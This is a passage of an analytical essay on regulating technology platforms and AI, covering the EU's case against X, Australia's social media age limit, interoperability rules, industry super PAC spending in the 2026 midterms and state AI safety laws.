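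The American objection is weak against the fine, because X can stop selling misleading ticks in France and keep selling them in Texas. It is strong against an order to delete a post everywhere, because that binds people who had no vote on it. In 2019 the EU's highest court held, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician, that EU law does not prevent national courts from making such orders. Europeans can make the same objection, since they have long lived under moderation rules that companies wrote in California.

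X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, alleging "grave procedural errors" and bias (Digital Journal). The case is the first court challenge to a fine under the Digital Services Act. A body that investigates, judges and fines a company needs an independent court above it, and it should publish its reasons promptly. The Commission fined X partly for a lack of transparency, but did not publish the decision until May, five months later (MLex, *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026). Congressional Republicans had already released it in January (Fabbri, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, 2026).

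X has agreed to improve its record of advertisements and let researchers collect public data for free. It has six months from July to do so, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), although an advisory board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient. The Commission has also obtained binding promises from Meta to give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, as Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reports. A republican should especially welcome Meta's promises, because they make the owner's power easier to contest without transferring it to officials.

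Grok, the chatbot built into X, is under investigation. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of such images a "low risk item". Even a minimal state would punish people for making these pictures. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms such as X to look for the danger beforehand, and X's reports suggest that a company allowed to define its own risks can omit the worst one.

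### A minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The networks can face fines, but children and parents can't. Parents also can't give permission for their own child. The argument for the law has four premises:

1. Social media harms a substantial number of children.
2. Children can't judge the risk well, and parents can't deal with it alone, because a child whose friends are all online is isolated without an account.
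3. A minimum age will keep enough children off to reduce the harm.
4. The harm it prevents is greater than what it costs everyone else.

The evidence on harm is mixed. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that the use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. But a small average effect can hide large effects on a few children, and correlation doesn't establish cause. A later study drew on the different dates when Facebook reached American colleges between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. That is better evidence of cause, although it concerns an early version of Facebook and students old enough to join under the Australian law.

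There is stronger evidence that families face a collective problem. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students what it would take for them to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. Many were using a service they wished nobody had. A law can solve this problem where individual choice can't, and even someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences has to take that seriously. But these figures are averages, and a ban would also override the students who wanted to stay.

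The first results from Australia's ban are weak. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months later. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share using the platforms fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. If everyone with an account also used it, the share using platforms without one rose from 33.5 to 39.4 per cent. Those children may have lost the parental controls that come with an account. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) adds that most children used social media as often as before, while their parents knew less about it.

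The regulator blames the platforms for weak age checks and is investigating five of them. The government compares the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who expected full compliance within three months, since some teenagers drink despite the age limit. If fewer children join each year, the pressure on the rest to join may also weaken. But the comparison overlooks the loss of privacy for adults, since a barman doesn't keep a copy of each customer's ID.

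Suppose an age check mistakes 2 per cent of adults for children. In a country with 20 million adult users, 400,000 of them must then prove their age in another way or lose their accounts. Those who send in identity documents risk having them stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted in appeals against age decisions. Australian platforms are not allowed to make official documents the only way to prove age, but the alternatives, such as estimating age from a face, make more mistakes. More accurate checks would therefore make the law more effective but also more intrusive, unless they keep no records.

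Libertarians disagree about age limits for social media because their principles were made for adults. Mill excluded children from his principle that society may not restrict people for their own good. Some libertarians can therefore accept these limits as they accept those for alcohol, while others will say that the decision belongs to parents, who have no say under the Australian law. Someone who values positive liberty can defend the law as protecting a child's ability to become self-governing, or oppose it because fifteen-year-olds learn politics by taking part.

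John Ruddick, a Libertarian Party member of the New South Wales parliament, leads a group that has challenged the law in court. Australia has no national bill of rights, but its High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) lists hearings for November 2026.

American courts have recently allowed some similar laws. Florida can enforce its social media ban for teens, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*, and an appeals court upheld Ohio's limits in June 2026. In July, another appeals court blocked Texas from making platforms screen out "harmful" material for minors but upheld its curbs on targeted advertising, according to MediaPost's *Court Blocks Texas 'Harmful Content' Curbs, Upholds Ad-Targeting's* (2026). This distinction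 is sensible because a rule about advertising doesn't require the state to decide which ideas are harmful.

### Rules that make it easier to leave

The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed alongside the Digital Services Act, applies to "gatekeepers", a small group of companies that includes Apple, Google and Meta. Apple must allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU, and Meta must let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask.

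The argument for requiring platforms to connect with rivals starts from a premise that libertarians often defend, that people are freer when they can leave a service that treats them badly. If some owners make leaving hard by refusing to connect, then requiring them to do so gives users more choice without restricting what anyone says or buys. It also reduces domination, because owners have less power over users who can leave.

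A follower of Rothbard rejects the conclusion because Apple made the iPhone and may decide what runs on it. A classical liberal can reply that the person who bought the phone owns it now. Some libertarians would rather repeal laws that protect incumbents than add new regulations. Facebook used one such law, on computer crime, to sue Power Ventures, which let people see several social networks in one place. In 2016 an American appeals court held that Power had broken the law by continuing to connect after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given permission. If the state stopped enforcing such laws, rivals could connect without anybody ordering Facebook to help them.

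That proposal is attractive because regulators wouldn't need to design the connection. But Facebook could still block rivals by technical means, and a user would have little protection if a careless rival leaked her friends' messages. A duty to connect addresses the blocking but requires more regulation, and it needs security rules to address the leaks.

Results so far are modest. The game Fortnite returned to iPhones in the EU in August 2024, four years after Apple had removed it in a dispute over payments. Setapp, one of the first alternative app stores, announced in early 2026 that it would close, blaming complicated business terms. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Meta later agreed to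 offer a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

In November 2025 Meta named BirdyChat and Haiket, two small services, as the first to connect to WhatsApp. Signal, a better-known rival, had already declined because it feared for its users' privacy. The Act also doesn't require Facebook or Instagram to exchange posts with other networks, so it doesn't yet help people who stay on a social network only because their friends are there.

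Users have also faced delays and missing features. Threads reached the EU in December 2023, five months after its American launch, and Apple has held back some iPhone features in Europe, citing the Act. Apple has an interest in making the law look harmful, so its explanation calls for some caution, but Europeans still can't use those features.

### Permissionless innovation and precaution

All these disputes reflect an underlying disagreement about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Permissionless innovation is the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and regulated only after harm is shown. The American policy writer Adam Thierer defended it in a 2014 book with that title. The precautionary principle, which Andreessen's manifesto lists as an enemy, reverses that default.

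Suppose a new feature has a 90% chance of being worth 10 a year to users and a 10% chance of doing 50 a year in damage. If people would notice the damage and stop it after one year, launching immediately is worth 85 on average over ten years. Testing for two years first, with perfect tests, is worth 72, because users lose two years of benefits. But if a harmful feature would stay in use for four years, launching immediately is worth only 70.

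Whether the law should require permission by default therefore depends on how long mistakes last. A company can withdraw a badly designed button overnight, so making the company ask permission first seems wasteful. Mistakes last longer when network effects lock users in or when the damage is hard to see. Withdrawing the Grok tool could not undo the pictures of children that people had already made and shared.

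Bad laws also last. Economists who studied Google's app store estimated that the EU's 2018 privacy law led to the removal of about a third of apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can say which of the missing apps would have become popular. Anyone who wants companies to test products before launch has a reason to want legislators to test rules too, for instance by giving them an expiry date. Australia did part of this when eSafety surveyed children before the ban began, which is why the disappointing results are known.

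Defenders of permissionless innovation often credit American success to Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law did let small companies grow without having lawyers review every comment. But Congress created that protection by majority vote and, in doing so, removed claims that injured people might otherwise have brought, which makes Section 230 a poor example of markets working without the state.

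### Who knows enough to make the rules

Legislators often know little about software, and interested parties can exploit that. Florida's law originally exempted any company that owned a theme park in the state, which covered Disney. The legislature repealed the exemption the next year, after Disney criticised a different law. A concern for free speech does not easily explain either decision.

Companies know far more, but they have little reason to act on that knowledge when the people harmed are not their customers, or when the injuries take years to appear. They can also keep it secret, which strengthens the case for disclosure rules. If researchers can see which advertisements a platform ran and what it recommended, legislators can learn whether a further law is needed, and voters can judge the law afterwards.

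Disclosure rules also have drawbacks. A small network can't afford the lawyers and auditors that Meta can, so heavy reporting duties may protect the largest companies from competition. The EU's threshold of 45 million users reduces that risk. Governments and others could also misuse data about what people read, so researchers should get it without names wherever possible.

### A public sphere without a single owner

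The most ambitious democratic argument is based on what the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the public sphere, the places where citizens discuss common affairs and form opinions. People can't govern themselves together unless they can hear one another's arguments. If one owner can secretly decide which arguments spread, citizens don't enter the debate as equals, even if each still has one vote. Proponents conclude that a democracy may prevent anyone from having that power.

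A libertarian can accept much of this, since Hayek also wanted power dispersed. But objecting to control by a single owner does not by itself justify giving control to the legislature. A parliament that sets the balance of opinion on every network becomes a single controller with an interest in the next election. The argument therefore supports rules that create more places for people to speak much more strongly than it supports the Texas law. It also supports telling users how a feed works and letting them choose another way of sorting it, as the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to do.

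The premise about the owner's power can also be false. If people get their news from several networks, television and friends, no single source controls the debate. Someone making this argument about X has to show that its users have few other sources, but many of them have others.

### If freedom and democracy do not conflict

Thiel's idea of the internet as an escape from politics counts against all of these laws, but only if freedom and democracy conflict. If they don't, there is no general reason to prefer an owner's rules to a legislature's, and each law has to be judged on what it does.

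Even if freedom and democracy are compatible in general, a law passed by a majority can still reduce someone's freedom. An adult who stops discussing politics on a website because the law requires it to check her passport has lost some freedom, however many people voted for the check.

Most of the remaining arguments hold for both libertarians and democrats. Democrats have their own reason to protect owners' editorial choices from legislators, who would be adjusting the mix of opinion while standing for election. The objections to vague duties, secret requests and stored passports are equally strong for supporters of parliamentary rule. The case against misleading verification ticks rests on a rule against fraud that libertarians already accept, and the case for connecting services rests on users' freedom to leave, which libertarians also value.

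A libertarian and a democrat who both reject Thiel's claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible could agree to oppose Texas's HB 20 and to support disclosing what officials ask platforms to delete. They would probably still disagree about whether Apple must open the iPhone, because that depends on what its ownership covers. They would also disagree about Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, which applies even when parents who know their fifteen-year-old well think she is ready.

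## How founders' money and views enter lawmaking

A founder can argue about age limits for social media or app stores on the iPhone like anyone else, but can also spend $25 million to help choose the legislators who will vote on such laws. Whether founders' views deserve the influence they get is a separate question.

### What an interested argument is worth

In the mid-1990s the American government let companies export web browsers only with weak, 40-bit encryption. Marc Andreessen's company, Netscape, objected that the limit left customers unprotected. Netscape wanted to sell the stronger version abroad, so the objection served its interests, but it was also correct. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the keys in about eight days using some 120 workstations. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

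People can check the reasons given in an argument, and the arguer's motives don't make those reasons better or worse. Testimony is different because listeners have to rely on the speaker. If a founder tells a committee that a rule would force the company to withdraw its product, legislators usually can't inspect the accounts or the code, so they have to consider how likely the founder would be to say this if it were false.

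Suppose legislators think there is an even chance that a rule would be ruinous. If a neutral expert who is right 90 per cent of the time says it would be, the chance rises to 90 per cent. A founder might give the same warning 95 per cent of the time if the rule were ruinous and 60 per cent if it were not, so the founder's warning raises the chance only to 61 per cent. But if the founder says the rule would do no harm, the chance falls to 11 per cent, because founders would rarely say that about a ruinous rule.

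Statements against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight, although they can be hard to identify. The AI company Anthropic, for example, supported California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans, but it already published one, so the law added little to its obligations. Officials who want more powers and campaigners who raise money from public alarm are also interested parties, and legislators should discount their testimony in the same way.

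Founders know things that legislators need to hear, including what has gone wrong inside their companies, what a safeguard costs and how engineers would get round a badly drafted rule. But they have no special knowledge of how much privacy or safety people should give up for a cheaper service.

### Access, office and threats to leave

Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024. Some lobbying supplies useful information, but donors also get meetings more easily. In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting. When the request described the attendees as constituents, 2.4 per cent of the offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 per cent when it described them as donors. The experimenters chose the description at random,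 so the donors' other qualities can't explain the difference.

Some technology investors and founders have held office themselves. In 2025 Elon Musk led a White House effort to cut federal agencies, including some that regulated his companies. That December, Trump ordered two advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). The advisers were David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Peter Thiel at PayPal, and Michael Kratsios, Thiel's former chief of staff. That doesn't show that either man acted for Thiel, but few people affected by AI have former colleagues in such jobs.

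Owners of news organisations can influence politics without talking to a politician. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos stopped the *Washington Post* from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. Readers could punish him by cancelling their subscriptions, and more than 250,000 did, but they couldn't restore the endorsement.

Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2016 Uber and Lyft spent over $8 million on a referendum in Austin, Texas, to remove a rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers. They lost by 56 per cent to 44 and stopped operating in the city two days later. In 2017 the Texas legislature replaced Austin's rule with a weaker one for the whole state, and both companies came back.

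### Why the largest donors moved

In 2016 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. Thiel gave $1.25 million to support Trump, which made news because so few people in the industry backed him. In 2022 Thiel gave about $15 million to help elect JD Vance to the Senate. In 2024 Musk spent about $290 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz also endorsed Trump that year, though Andreessen had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016.

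Most of the shift in money came from Musk. Employees of the largest technology companies still gave mainly to Democrats in 2024, and Horowitz said that autumn he would also donate to groups supporting Harris.

Ideology explains part of the change, since Musk had complained for years about progressive views on gender and speech. Andreessen and Horowitz blamed the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, and a proposal to tax gains on unsold shares. Their complaint about regulation fits the founders' answers in the 2017 survey better than their complaint about tax does.

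Business interest best explains the gifts to Trump's inauguration. Amazon, Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI each gave $1 million after Trump had won, when the money could no longer affect the result. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes these gifts as the start of an effort that turned to Congress in 2026. By its count, AI developers, investors and executives gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections.

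### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million. The network supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules in place of state laws.

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the super PACs' total at $80.8 million. The network had already claimed more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that figure includes affiliated groups, at least one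 of which doesn't have to name its donors. The network also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money is not spent on elections. Industry money therefore supported both more and less regulation.

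The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress in 2026. By Citation Needed's figures, nearly all the money Leading the Future spent to oppose candidates went against him. The table lists his primary and four other competitive races where the network spent money.

| Candidate | Race | Leading the Future's spending | Result |
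|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | New York 12th District, primary | $8.1 million against | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana 1st District | $590,000 for | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for, in the primary | Lost in November |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida 25th District | $260,000 for | Won |

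The figure for Buckhout comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the others from Sataua.

Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what his industry opponents spent. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future wanted the seat to go to someone who opposed AI regulation, it failed. But it may have taught other legislators that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

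After the primaries, the network spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. A network can back many winners this way without changing any result. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

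The defeats do not prove that the advertising had no effect. Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger about AI data centres. Many of the Republicans whom the industry backed might have lost by more without its help. But earlier research suggests that spending has a small effect. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) compared House elections in which the same two candidates met more than once, and found that an extra $100,000 in campaign spending added about a third of a percentage point or less to a candidate's share of the vote.

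### Three state laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Because these laws mainly require disclosure, they also help legislators check testimony from founders who have a stake in the outcome against a published plan or an incident report.

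Opponents have tried to override such laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. He asked for a national law that would replace state rules but leave states free to protect children and to decide how their own governments use AI.

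Pressure can change a law without a court ruling, as Colorado shows. The state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

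Congress has not agreed on a national AI law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan published in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After the election, Trahan proposed changing it so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

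### Whose majority decides

If Congress passes a national standard, a national majority's decision replaces a state majority's. Californians lose the power to set stricter rules, but they help elect the Congress that sets the new ones and can change them by an ordinary vote. Texas similarly replaced Austin's rules with statewide ones in 2017. Majority rule doesn't determine which group of people should vote, so both a Californian and a national majority can claim authority over a product that people use everywhere.

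A ban on state laws with no federal rules in their place would be closer to a constitutional limit, because no majority would be regulating AI. The House's ten-year ban was mostly of this kind, but it would have been a fragile limit because a later Congress could have repealed it.

Trump's order is harder to defend on democratic grounds. He won a national election, but no legislature voted for the order, and the Senate had recently rejected a similar policy almost unanimously. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order leaves the final decision to the courts, but states have to pay for lawyers and may lose federal money while they wait for a ruling.

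A democrat should take seriously two of the order's reasons for overriding state laws. One is that fifty sets of rules are a burden, particularly for start-ups. This objection has little force against the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It was a better objection to Colorado's original law, which also covered businesses that used other companies' AI.

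The other reason is that state laws can affect people in other states. A company may well use the same safety plan everywhere, so Californian voters affect what Texans get. Americans complain that Europe's platform laws affect them in a similar way. The effect matters little when it lets a Texan read the safety plan too, but it would matter much more if a California law changed the answers an AI model gave her.

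Libertarians can reasonably take either side. Those who want to disperse power should be wary of letting the federal government set a single national rule. Others will answer that a state can protect liberty from the federal government and still restrict trade with its neighbours. Trahan's proposal suits the first group better because it sets a minimum level of protection that states may exceed. It would not give Leading the Future the single set of rules it wants.

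### Whether distrust of politics is consistent with using it

Thiel wrote in 2009 that libertarians should try to escape politics, and then spent millions on elections. His company Palantir earned about $1.2 billion from the American government in 2024. Andreessen attacks central planning and has paid for a campaign to move AI policy from the states to the federal government. Critics see this as hypocrisy, or as a sign that these men object to government only when other people control it.

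A libertarian can reply that using politics in self-defence doesn't mean approving of it. A pacifist may lock the door against burglars, and someone who thinks a tax is theft may vote against it. Ayn Rand went further in 1966, arguing that only people who oppose public scholarships may accept them, as restitution for their taxes.

The reply works well for campaigning against a law that would restrict your own business. It also covers supporting a federal law that only blocks state restrictions, provided rivals get the same protection. It does not cover using the state against other people. Selling suspect-tracking software to a government is not self-defence, nor is asking for a subsidy or a rule that keeps competitors out.

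The founders' arguments can be right even if their conduct contradicts them, but their conduct is evidence of what they believe. Thiel's donations, for example, suggest that he doesn't think elections are as useless as he said in 2009.

### Money and political equality

A nurse who gives $50 to a campaign would need 500,000 donors like her to match Andreessen's $25 million. The democratic objection to such gifts can be put as follows:

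1. Democracy requires citizens to count as equals at an essential stage of making decisions.
2. Large donations help to decide who can run, which issues voters hear about and whom officials meet.
3. This influence comes from wealth, and not from having more supporters or better arguments.
4. So a democracy may limit such donations, even though everyone still has one vote.

Campaign Legal Center makes this argument about AI, warning that a few companies and billionaires are drowning out everyone else. It wants stricter disclosure rules, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates, and the Supreme Court decisions that allow unlimited spending overturned.

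Defenders of unlimited spending reply that reaching voters costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on speech. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's relative voice is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Defenders also object that incumbents would write the limits, and incumbents already have name recognition that challengers must pay for. A limit on advertising would also affect people unequally. Bezos could still publish opinions every day in a newspaper he owns, while a rival without one could not buy the same attention.

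The 2026 results support one part of this reply, that voters can resist money. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of cryptocurrency money spent against him. But the objection also concerns influence on officials, and the meeting experiment shows that donors can get more of their attention even when no election is in progress.

It is hard to say how much this attention changes policy. Researchers who re-examined a set of 1,779 policy questions found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of them. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. That suggests only a small advantage overall, but an average over so many questions can hide a large advantage on the few that matter most to one industry.

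Some reforms increase other people's influence without silencing anyone. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates, though a strict libertarian will object to the tax that pays for them. Disclosure of political spending is easier to agree on. Eight of the nine justices upheld it in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. The case for anonymity is much weaker for a corporation created to pass on millions of dollars than for an unpopular group such as the NAACP, the civil rights organization whose members it protected in Alabama in the 1950s.

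### What the public wants

In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent) wanted more. Opinion about technology companies in general was less one-sided in 2024, when the Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans wanted more regulation of them.

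An Associated Press poll the same month found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half thought the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

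Campaigns acted on this mood. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and has reason to play up the trend, but candidates don't usually pay for messages they expect to fail. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to Stan.

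Legislators can't learn which law to pass from general poll questions about regulation, because those questions leave out the drawbacks. Someone who wants more regulation of AI may still oppose an age check that requires a passport. People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). But when Navigator asked people whom they trusted most to regulate AI, they chose independent experts from outside government and the industry.
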